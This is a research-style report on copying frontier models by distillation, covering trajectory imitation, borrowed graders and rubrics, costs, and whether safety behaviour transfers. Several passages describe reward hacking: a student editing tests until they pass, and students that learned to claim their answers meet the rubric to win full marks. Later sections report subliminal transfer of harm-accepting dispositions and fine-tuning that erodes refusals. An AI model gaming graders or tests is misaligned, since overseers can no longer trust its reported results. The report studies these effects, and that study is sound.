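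Training on some successful runs can make the student model worse. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found successful trajectories in which the agent kept rereading the same files before stumbling on the fix. These made up under 4% of the data for a 32-billion-parameter student, but removing them raised its score from 36.4% to 40.0%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, ranked 155,144 successful trajectories by how orderly the work was. Students trained on the top-ranked trajectories did better than students trained on a random selection.

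Filtering the records too strictly may also be a mistake. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that keeping only successful runs can remove failed installations and abandoned repairs, from which a student model could learn to recover. *HumanPhys* (2026), which trained a small model to use visual measurement tools, kept 605 trajectories from GPT-6-Sol and discarded every run with a retry or a failed tool response. Such a filter would discard the whole repair in the `median()` example because of one `TypeError`.

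None of these experiments included a matched student trained only on the finished code. The nearest comparison comes from results that Yang, Lieret and colleagues collected from other projects. SWE-Fixer, a 72-billion-parameter system trained on about 110,000 bug reports without environments in which to run the code, scored 32.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The group's own 32-billion-parameter student scored 40.2% after training on 5,016 trajectories. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the steps toward a fix are more useful for training than the finished fix.

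### Expensive to produce, cheap to record

Before an agent can practise on a real bug, someone has to get the old version of the project running with the right dependencies and tests. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time on this for their 2,438 tasks, which came from only 11 projects. Zhao and colleagues had agents do this work, sifting 6 million proposed code changes to produce 100,000 tasks. Four doctoral students checked 100 of these tasks and found 94 valid. An agent then has to attempt the tasks, and long attempts often fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 36% of the 17,906 attempts for *SWE-smith*.

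Recording a finished agent's work costs far less than developers spend on environments. Shen and colleagues estimate that each *SWE-smith* trajectory cost about $0.52, including the bug report, which puts all 17,906 attempts at about $9,300. Their own method needs no tests. The teacher model changes a project, describes the change, and tries in a second run to reproduce it from the description. Data and training together cost $2,000, and the resulting model outperformed earlier fully open ones. They estimate that reaching the same score with RL would cost 26 times as much. Training on unverified runs worked as well as training on verified ones, so a copier that records an agent at ordinary work may not need a checker either.

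The copier doesn't get a way to improve further. The developer also has the failed attempts from training and the rule that scored them, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest how useful these are. They used 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures to train a second model to judge whether a run had succeeded, which someone with only the teacher's successes could not have done. When that model picked the best of 16 attempts, the agent's score rose from 20.6% to 32.0%.

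Training the student to imitate its own successes is not enough either. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their student's successful runs to the training data, the student's score on an easier version of the benchmark fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. Lauffer and colleagues' larger student also got much worse. RL can use a model's own attempts more effectively, but it requires tasks and a scoring rule.

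### Whether small errors compound

The main objection to copying an agent by imitation is that it should break down on long tasks. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the standard argument in 2010. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in a situation the teacher also reached. After a mistake it may be somewhere the teacher never was, with no example to follow, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. A mistake at step $t$ of a $T$-step task then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

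$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 1%, this allows about 13 bad steps in a 50-step task and about 50 in a 100-step task. A student that always recovered at once would average half a bad step and one bad step.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that this growth isn't inherent in imitation. The older argument takes the error rate per step as fixed. But a longer demonstration also contains more examples, and the log-probability loss adds up over all of them, so a student that fits it well matches the teacher's whole trajectories and not just single steps. In the simplest case, with a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, the reward the student loses is at most of the order of

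$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the student could learn, and $R$ is the largest possible reward for a task. The length $T$ doesn't appear. If a bug fix simply passes or fails, $R$ is 1 however many steps it takes. If every step earns a reward, $R$ grows with $T$ and so does the loss, but only in proportion.

The guarantee holds only if the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly. A 32-billion-parameter model can't do that for a frontier model, so a copier could still face the older problem.

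Lauffer and colleagues found that students trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet drifted away from it over the course of a task. They compared the agents using a numerical summary of everything each had seen and done up to a given turn. The gap between student and teacher shrank until about turn 10, grew sharply until turn 30 and then grew more slowly. They then let a student begin each repair and had Claude take over at a random turn, so that the record showed how to continue from the student's own position. A student trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations scored 36.0%, while one trained on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations and 961 of these corrected runs scored 40.0%.

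In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), Li, Qiang and colleagues went further and asked the teacher for its next action at every turn, whether the student or the teacher was in control. They adapted DAgger, a 2011 method by Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon that reduces the worst-case growth of errors with task length from quadratic to linear. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

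| Student | Untrained | Ordinary imitation | Teacher's actions in the student's situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.2 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7 | 23.4 | 29.8 |

Ordinary imitation thus provided over 70% of the total gain for both students. Compounding errors do hurt imitation, but on these tasks they were far from making it fail. The corrections also require a teacher that can still be queried, so a copier with only stored trajectories can't get them.

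The smaller student learned much of its finishing habit, submitting a fix rather than stopping without one, from ordinary imitation. It submitted a fix in 52.1% of cases before training and 97.6% afterwards. The share of submitted fixes that worked rose only slightly, from about 21% to 23%. The extra submissions were probably on harder bugs, so the student may also have become somewhat better at repair. Still, deciding when to stop seems to be one of the easier habits to copy.

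These repairs took at most about 100 turns. Frontier agents now do much longer jobs, where drift may do more harm. RL may be more valuable on those jobs, because Zhu and colleagues found that it mainly taught agents to recover from errors. A skilled teacher makes few errors, so its record contains few recoveries to imitate.

### Unfamiliar tools

Training on many different tools helps with new ones, though unevenly. Xu and colleagues' students did clearly better than their untrained versions on MCP-Universe, which has 231 tasks on 11 real servers, most of them absent from the training data. On τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, average scores rose by 2 to 6 points. But in its telecom section, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 16.7% to 10.5%, and the two larger students didn't improve.

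The form of the training conversations mattered as well as the tools. When the 14-billion-parameter student trained only on single requests, its score dropped from 44.5% to 37.0% on the simulated retail customers in an earlier version of the benchmark. It reached 48.5% after Xu and colleagues added longer conversations, more varied tasks and requests that the available tools couldn't meet.

Student models can depend on the exact format of the tools they trained with. The *SERA* students learned with the tools of SWE-agent, a research program for running coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has similar tools with different names and conventions. Shen and colleagues found that the students did significantly worse when any detail differed, even the spacing in a directory listing, and sometimes kept checking an edit they had already made correctly. The team wrote a translator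 between the two formats. A company that controls its own agent software can avoid this problem by using the same format in training and deployment.

In a worse case, the student calls tools that don't exist. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) tested a form of distillation that kept the part of the teacher's signal that makes tokens more likely and dropped the part that makes them less likely. The student learned its original task, but on τ²-bench, 7,531 of its 8,573 well-formed calls used tool names that weren't on the list it had been given.

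Narrow training can help a copier that needs only a narrow skill. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a large web framework, and it solved 52.2% of the Django bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, solved 51.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A student trained on 10,000 trajectories from a mix of other projects solved 45.6%.

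## Experiments with reward signals

A copier can't get a developer's graders, rubrics and environments by querying the model, because they never leave the developer's servers. But it can create substitutes by asking the finished model to score answers, explain its standards, or write new tasks with ways to check the answers. The Frontier Model Forum lists grading among the ways copiers misuse models, and notes that they may ask for the whole method behind a score. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. The model's judgement seems most useful to copiers for work such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. The evidence that models trained this way improve is also weakest there, because another model usually has to grade the test.

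### Learning from GPT-4's ratings

The idea is older than the current dispute. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, holds 64,000 prompts with four answers each from various models, and GPT-4's ratings of those answers. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used it to train a chat model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt $x$ they took the top-rated answer $y_w$ and a random other one $y_l$, and minimised

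$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_S(y_w\mid x)}{P_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_S(y_l\mid x)}{P_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $P_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the student may move. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

After imitating GPT-3.5's conversations, the model scored 6.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. Training on the rated pairs then raised its score to 7.00. When Tunstall and colleagues instead trained it to imitate only the top-rated answers, its score fell to 6.19. So GPT-4's ratings helped only when the training also used the lower-rated answers. But GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, so part of the gain may just reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

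### Scores on the student's own attempts

The answers in UltraFeedback came from other models, so they didn't necessarily contain the student's own mistakes. Newer methods have the student write the attempts. Suppose a student tries the `median()` repair four times. One attempt works, two return the lower of the two middle values, and in the fourth the student edits the tests until they pass. A teacher scores them 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Training weights each attempt by how far its score is from the average of 0.5, so the first attempt becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.4, and the others become less likely, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

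Imitation can't directly discourage a model from editing the tests, because a good teacher never does this and its records contain no example of the mistake and nothing that marks it as wrong. Imitation makes the mistake rarer only by making other text more likely.

*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) isolates the effect of training a student on its own attempts rather than on those of a guiding model. The guiding model was given the grading rubric, but the student, Qwen2.5-7B, was not. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the student scored 0.169 before training. It scored 0.215 after training with guidance on its own attempts, and 0.154 when the guiding model wrote the attempts.

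*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat, as the teacher and a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as the student. The student made eight attempts at each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and the teacher gave each attempt a single overall score. Reinforcement learning on those scores raised the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 62.5%.

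Qwen3-4B, the student, can run with or without a long reasoning trace, and the 24.2% is its score without one. In the same experiments, it scored 70.4% with reasoning switched on, before this training. Much of the training may therefore have taught it to do without a long trace what it could already do with one. With reasoning on, training with the teacher's scores raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, less than one problem out of 30.

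Querying the teacher about every attempt is also expensive, as *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out. A copier can instead collect the teacher's answers once and train its own grader on them. Ye, Dong and colleagues did this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), using GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 everyday prompts. They trained a discriminator, a model that learns to score the teacher's answers higher than the student's. They used its score as the student's reward and kept training the discriminator as the student improved.

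On held-out prompts, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after plain imitation and 52.1 after training with the discriminator. GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, scored 51.7. The untrained student trailed its teacher by only 1.7 points, so this test can't measure much of the difference between them, but human annotators also tended to prefer the discriminator-trained models. The method did badly in mathematics. When Hong and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B without reasoning, the AIME 2024 score rose only to 27.5%. They suspect that the discriminator could easily recognise all the student's attempts and so barely distinguished good ones from bad. In any case, the discriminator learns to detect text that resembles the teacher's, and a correct answer may not resemble it.

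### Asking for the standards behind a score

A teacher can also write down what a good answer needs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write a separate rubric for each training question. One question concerns a patient with severe acidosis who weighs 65 kg and has a base deficit of 40. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, which yields a total of 780 units of bicarbonate, and another 5 for recommending only about 150 in the first four hours. It gives 4 for explaining why a full correction would be dangerous. A grader marks each item $c_j$ as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is the weighted share

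$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In the variant that worked best, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

The table shows what Qwen2.5-7B scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations after several kinds of training on others from the same set.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall score from a grader | 23.9 |
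| Overall score from a grader with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Training with a rubric clearly worked better than training with a bare score. But giving the grader a good answer for comparison helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written without such an answer, and a copier can buy good answers directly from the teacher. Model-written rubrics based on good answers matched the human-written ones. These results call for some caution because GPT-4o mini was the grader in both training and testing, so the students may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o mini scores highly. On multiple-choice science questions, where an answer is either right or wrong, training with rubrics beat training with bare scores by at most 7% in relative terms.

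A stronger model's rubrics were only slightly better than a weaker one's. When Gunjal and colleagues had different models write rubrics without reference answers, students scored 34.2% with rubrics from GPT-4o and 31.9% with rubrics from Qwen-7B, which anyone can download. A copier would therefore gain little from a closed model's rubrics, at least with the models of that time and questions of this difficulty.

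One practical advantage of rubrics is that a copier can keep them and have a smaller open model do the grading. Gunjal and colleagues tested graders of several sizes. Students scored 25.0% to 27.9% when the graders used rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% when they didn't, and the weakest grader benefited most.

Hong and colleagues went further and had GPT-5.2-chat write each rubric after comparing four of its own answers with the student's eight attempts, so the criteria could target what this student was getting wrong. In one problem, the student had to show that an equation has no solution. One attempt had most of the argument, while another invented a derivation and guessed 337. These attempts scored 0.70 and 0.55 without the rubric, and 0.77 and 0.23 with it.

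On AIME 2024, rubrics gave 65.0% and bare scores 62.5%, again a difference of less than one problem. The rubric result fell to 47.1% when the teacher supplied one answer instead of four, below the 60.8% from a rubric written from the question alone. A single answer probably leads to criteria that reward its particular method and penalise other valid ones, so a copier that uses only one teacher answer could do worse than one that uses none.

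### Tasks and checks written by a model

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to generate rubrics for about 40,000 existing questions in medicine and science. Specialists would have needed years to write them. The rubrics vary in quality. One chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The generated rubric repeats the word and awards 4 points for explaining the effect of immulcifiers. A student model trained on this item learns to accept a mistake in the question.

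A model can write the questions too, and in programming it doesn't have to be a frontier model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter coding model invent puzzles about short programs and solve them. A Python interpreter ran the programs to check the puzzles and the answers. This training used no outside questions and raised the model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%.

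A frontier teacher could still write harder and more realistic tasks, but bad ones are not always easy to discard. Running a bad programming puzzle through an interpreter exposes it, while a bad medical question comes with a rubric that looks as plausible as a good question's. If a copier takes both the task and the check from the same teacher, it has no independent way to catch errors that the two share.

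### Token probabilities as a reward

An open-weight teacher can give far more detailed feedback than a single score. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* tests a version of the method that DeepSeek used to merge its V4 specialist models. The reward for each token of the student's attempt is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so a token gets a large penalty if the teacher assigns it a much lower probability than the student does. The essay compares this method to having a chess coach grade each of your moves, and ordinary imitation to watching a grandmaster play.

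One example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treats it as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalise the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from that reasoning. A single score for the whole attempt couldn't have located the error.

Training a student on feedback from a teacher's probabilities can take much less compute than RL. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, in which a student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after imitation. RL then raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while feedback from a teacher's probabilities raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own test, Thinking Machines started from a Qwen3-8B base model that scored 60% after imitating 400,000 examples. Teacher feedback raised the score to 70%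 with between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that more imitation would have needed, though the figure for imitation is an extrapolation because nobody ran it.

A second experiment compares the method with RL more directly. Thinking Machines trained a base model with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's level with 50 to 100 times less compute than the RL run. The student's compute total excludes that run, which a copier avoids because the teacher already exists.

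Copiers of closed models can rarely use this method because they don't get the teacher's probabilities. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that the teacher and student also often have to share a tokenizer, the scheme that divides text into tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two need compatible ways of thinking, and that a higher-scoring teacher doesn't help if it has nothing new to teach.

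Developers copying a closed model may lose little by not seeing its token probabilities. Hong and colleagues trained a student with feedback from an open teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 with text-only rubrics and 47.9% with token probabilities. The rubric score ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 90% of the time. The teacher's probability did so only 35% of the time, which is below chance, perhaps because the teacher assigns higher probability to fluent text in its own style. Token probabilities may have done so much worse here than at Thinking Machines because this student had not first imitated hundreds of thousands of examples, as the Thinking Machines student had.

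### The price of 40,000 grades

A modest RL run might use 5,000 tasks with eight attempts each, for a total of 40,000 grades. If each grade takes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the run uses 120 million input and 20 million output tokens for grading. At Mechanize's assumed price of $15 per million tokens for both input and output, grading would cost $2,100, or about 5 cents per grade. Providers usually charge less for input, so the actual cost is probably lower. Hong and colleagues estimate that their full procedure cost about $1,500 in API fees, including the teacher's answers, the rubrics and the grading.

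Human grades cost far more than a model's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares RL from AI feedback with RL from human feedback, put a human label at $0.67 and a model's at $0.06. At $0.67, 40,000 labels would cost $26,800. But that price was for reading about 300 words, at a commercial rate of 11 cents per 50 words. At the same rate, grading 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,250 words, would cost $4.95 each time and $198,000 in total. Specialists would cost more. If a doctor took ten minutes per answer and charged $100 an hour, the grades would cost about $667,000.

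The model's grades become expensive at large scale because RL needs new ones for every new attempt. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million attempts during training. At 5 cents each, grading them would have cost around $265,000, nearly as much as all the GPU time for R1's post-training. DeepSeek avoided this cost by using simple automatic checks.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human judgements as noisy but with little bias, and a model's as more consistent but more biased. Noise averages out over 40,000 grades, but bias remains and the student learns it. This may partly explain why, as Lambert reports, frontier developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences do about as well.

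### Students that exploit the grader

A copier that uses the frontier model as a grader may get different scores from those the developer's grader would give, because the model learned to write high-scoring answers, and judging someone else's answers is a different skill. Even the developer's grader only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it with RL learns to exploit its errors.

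Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Then they trained language models against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, but the score from the stand-in rose, peaked and fell. For RL, the true gain followed

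$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the grader. The peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If the formula still holds further out, the entire gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. A copier watching only the borrowed grader's score sees steady progress throughout.

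Ye and colleagues saw something similar when they stopped updating their discriminator. After about 300 training steps, the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With regular updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The updates work because they let the discriminator compare the student's latest answers with the teacher's, a correction that is missing when a copier uses a fixed rubric and a fixed grader.

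In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained student models on science questions with rubrics, using the open model Qwen3-32B as the grader. One student first imitated answers from a teacher that could see the rubrics, then went through RL. After 600 steps of RL, 75.2% of its answers contained claims about their own quality. Asked to derive a probability distribution in physics, it described a derivation without giving one, said that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another student's answer that included equations.

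Wang and colleagues then told the same grader to ignore such claims and had it regrade the suspicious answers. The first student's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. It probably picked up the habit during the imitation stage, because a teacher that can see the rubric while writing may mention it. Before RL, a second student had instead learned from the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own attempts. Only 1.7% of its answers contained such claims, and its average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

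The choice of grader can change which training method appears better. When Qwen3-32B judged the answers during training, RL alone beat distillation alone on all three of the team's benchmarks. In the final comparison, GPT-4o mini graded the answers and had to quote supporting text for each point. Distillation then beat RL on the science questions for both Qwen students, scoring 0.705 against 0.651 for the larger one. Some of RL's earlier lead may have come from learning to score well with the grader used in training. Training guided by the teacher's token probabilities, followed by RL, scored highest in every case, much as distillation followed by RL did in mathematics.

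### When a free checker is enough

Much of the evidence for borrowed graders comes from mathematics, where a copier hardly needs one. The 17,000 problems that Hong and colleagues used have known answers, and a few lines of code can check a student's answer. Their main comparisons don't include RL with that simple check, so they don't isolate what grading by GPT-5.2-chat added. DAPO, the RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model, had reached its 50% on AIME 2024 with the same problem set and only an answer check.

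Training with a checker also does not limit the student to the teacher's accuracy. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) illustrates this with a single choice between a right and a wrong token. If the teacher picks the right token 30% of the time and the student already picks it 40% of the time, perfect imitation lowers the student to 30%. The paper's method, which also uses the checker's result, leaves the student at 40%.

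A grader can still help when answers can be checked automatically, because a correct final answer may rest on bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that penalises spurious steps in mathematics. It also describes a study in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones did better than using either alone.

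A frontier model's judgement should be worth most to a copier on tasks such as legal memos, research plans and advice to patients, where the realistic alternatives are paid experts or a weaker model's opinion. But exploitation of the grader is also hardest to notice on these tasks, because there is no answer key to check the grades against. A copier could have a model grade most attempts and send the difficult ones to people, an approach that Lambert's textbook also describes. If people checked 2,000 of the 40,000 attempts at $4.95 each, that would add about $9,900 to the $2,100 for the model's grades.

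## Experiments on whether safety behaviour carries over

When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude in February 2026, it warned that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but its post reports no safety test of a distilled model. Other researchers' experiments have had mixed results. Student models often comply with more harmful requests after training on a teacher model's harmless text, but they can also pick up the teacher's caution from text that never mentions safety. A copier that wants its model to refuse harmful requests can probably train it to do so cheaply without the teacher.

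"Retain" is slightly misleading, because a distilled model starts from the copier's own weights and has none of the teacher's safeguards to keep. It can acquire some from the teacher's text, and it can lose safety training it already had. Most of the experiments measure this loss, because they start from student models with safety training, whereas a base model has little safety training to lose.

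For external safeguards, the claim is true almost by definition. The classifiers that screen requests to Fable run on Anthropic's servers, and training on Claude's answers cannot put a classifier into the student. At most, the student could learn to imitate a block notice. The classifiers do affect the student indirectly, because answers they block never enter its training set. But harmless text about related work could still make the student more capable in a dangerous field.

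Safety behaviour is different because it is part of what produces the text.

### Caution learned from science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a teacher model's attitude to harm passes to student models through ordinary schoolwork. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers, using 22 short scenarios that each had two possible endings. In one scenario, keeping a system online means delaying a safety patch. The system goes offline for the patch in the careful ending and stays online in the other. They trained the harm-avoiding teacher towards the careful endings and the harm-accepting teacher towards the others. The third teacher was the unaltered Qwen3-32B, which they call "base" although it is post-trained.

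The teachers were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between meeting its goal at a stated risk to people and taking a safer option with some drawback. The unaltered teacher avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. All three scored almost the same on science questions and refused harmful requests at similar rates.

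The teachers then answered science questions from a pool of 16,364, writing out their reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer per question from each teacher. The three training sets therefore covered the same questions, and none contained harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen trained three students from different developers on each set. The table gives the percentage of ManagerBench cases in which each model avoided harm.

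| Model | Before distillation | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher itself | | 50.6 | 24.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |

All three students moved roughly towards the teacher they learned from. The column for the unaltered teacher is probably the most relevant to real copying, and that teacher made every student more cautious. Even the harm-accepting teacher slightly raised the scores of Ministral and Granite, which had started at or below its level.

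In one test case, the more profitable option carried a 5% risk of injury, including to pedestrians. The students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers listed the same benefits and risks. The first accepted the risk, citing the efficiency gain and industry norms, while the second rejected it on ethical and legal grounds.

The effect isn't universal. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, Granite's scores were 31.0%, 30.3% and 30.7%, so the choice of teacher made no difference. Ministral, from the same developer as those teachers, showed only small differences. With the Qwen3 teachers, Tang and Yen retrained two of the students with new random seeds, and the gap between the two altered conditions persisted, ranging from 17 to 28 points.

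Refusals did not follow the same pattern. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should mostly decline, distillation from the unaltered teacher raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate from 34.1% to 48.9%, but lowered Ministral's from 68.0% to 57.7% and Granite's from 32.7% to 24.6%. The type of teacher made no consistent difference, but the three teachers complied at nearly the same rate (29% to 31%), so there was hardly any difference for the students to inherit. The experiment provides good evidence that a model's way of weighing harm can transfer, but very little evidence about whether its refusals do.

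### Where the signal sits

Nothing in the science answers looks like advice about safety. Tang and Yen looked for the signal by comparing the next token each altered teacher would choose after the same text. The choices differed at only about 2% of positions, mostly on ordinary words and punctuation. The harm-accepting teacher's distinctive choices included "spread" and "how", and the harm-avoiding teacher's included "hold" and "outcome". When training skipped those positions, the gap between the two students shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. Skipping the same number of random positions did not shrink it consistently.

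Paraphrasing didn't remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models rewrite the teachers' answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained more cautious than the other teacher's. The rewriter also influenced the student. Ministral was the least cautious of the three models, and training on its rewrites made Qwen2.5-7B 10 to 27 points less harm-avoiding than before training, whichever teacher wrote the original. A copier that has its own model reconstruct a teacher's hidden reasoning may therefore be training partly on its own model's dispositions.

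### Subliminal learning and the shared starting model

*Imprinting* builds on a result from Alex Cloud and colleagues, who coined the term "subliminal learning" in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. Misaligned behaviour could pass on similarly, but transfer was reliable mainly when teacher and student came from the same starting model.

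A simplified version of their theoretical argument explains why. Suppose the student starts with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has the slightly altered weights $\theta_0+\Delta$. The student trains to match the teacher's numerical outputs on some inputs $x$, with squared error as the loss. If $J_x$ is the matrix that describes how the outputs change with the weights, a small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by about $\eta\sum_x J_x^\top J_x\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's alteration is

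$$\Delta^\top\Big(\eta\sum_x J_x^\top J_x\,\Delta\Big)=\eta\sum_x\|J_x\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

so the step never leads away from the teacher's alteration, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between its outputs and the teacher's no longer comes from $\Delta$ alone, and the guarantee disappears.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a student doesn't strictly need to share its teacher's starting weights to pick up the teacher's preference. A rival doesn't have a closed model's starting weights, so a strict need for them would reassure the model's developer, or disappoint it if it hoped that its safety training would spread. The researchers trained many small students on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite animal, and compared them with controls whose teacher had no such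 preference. Among Pythia students that shared the teacher's starting model, 97% gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase in that group was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the pre-training data both differed, 19% exceeded every control, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

Text unrelated to a preference can carry it between different models, but very weakly. The students of the Qwen3 teachers in *Imprinting* showed much larger shifts across model families, perhaps because a worked solution contains far more of the writer's habits than a list of numbers. When students had access to the teacher's token probabilities, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for those that shared the teacher's starting model. These experiments all tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models with 160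 million parameters, so they provide little evidence of how strongly a frontier model's safety behaviour would transfer.

### How much of a teacher's weakness passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured something closer to safety. They weakened the refusals of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by altering the models' internal activations to varying degrees. Each weakened teacher answered about 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh, unaltered copy of the same model trained on the answers. If $T_\alpha$ and $S_\alpha$ are the shares of harmful requests that teacher and student comply with at alteration strength $\alpha$, the transfer ratio is

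$$\tau(\alpha)=\frac{S_\alpha-S_0}{T_\alpha-T_0}$$

where $T_0$ belongs to the unaltered teacher and $S_0$ to a student trained on its answers. A ratio of 0 means that no weakness passed on, and 1 means that all of it did. The table shows compliance in percent on 100 harmful requests.

| Alteration | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
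| None | 1 | 2 | | 4 | 6 | |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

The Qwen students inherited much of the weakness at every strength shown. The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had almost stopped refusing. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's own safety training resisted the signal better. They didn't compare these results with those from a random alteration of the same size, so some of the harm may come from training on the output of any disturbed model. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers to the test requests were degenerate text.

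Their experiment differs from the situation Anthropic describes because the teacher and student had the same origin, and the researchers measured how a safety defect spreads, not how good safety behaviour does. The first row is still useful because it shows that training either student on harmless answers from a safe copy of itself barely changed it.

### Evidence that students become less safe

Concern about such damage predates the distillation dispute. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model on a handful of harmful examples could remove its refusals, and that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets also weakened them, though less. Qi and colleagues later traced the fragility to the first few tokens of a response. A reply usually continues as it began, so one that opens with an apology usually becomes a refusal. Nearly all harmless training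 examples open helpfully, which probably makes the model more likely to open that way when a request is harmful too.

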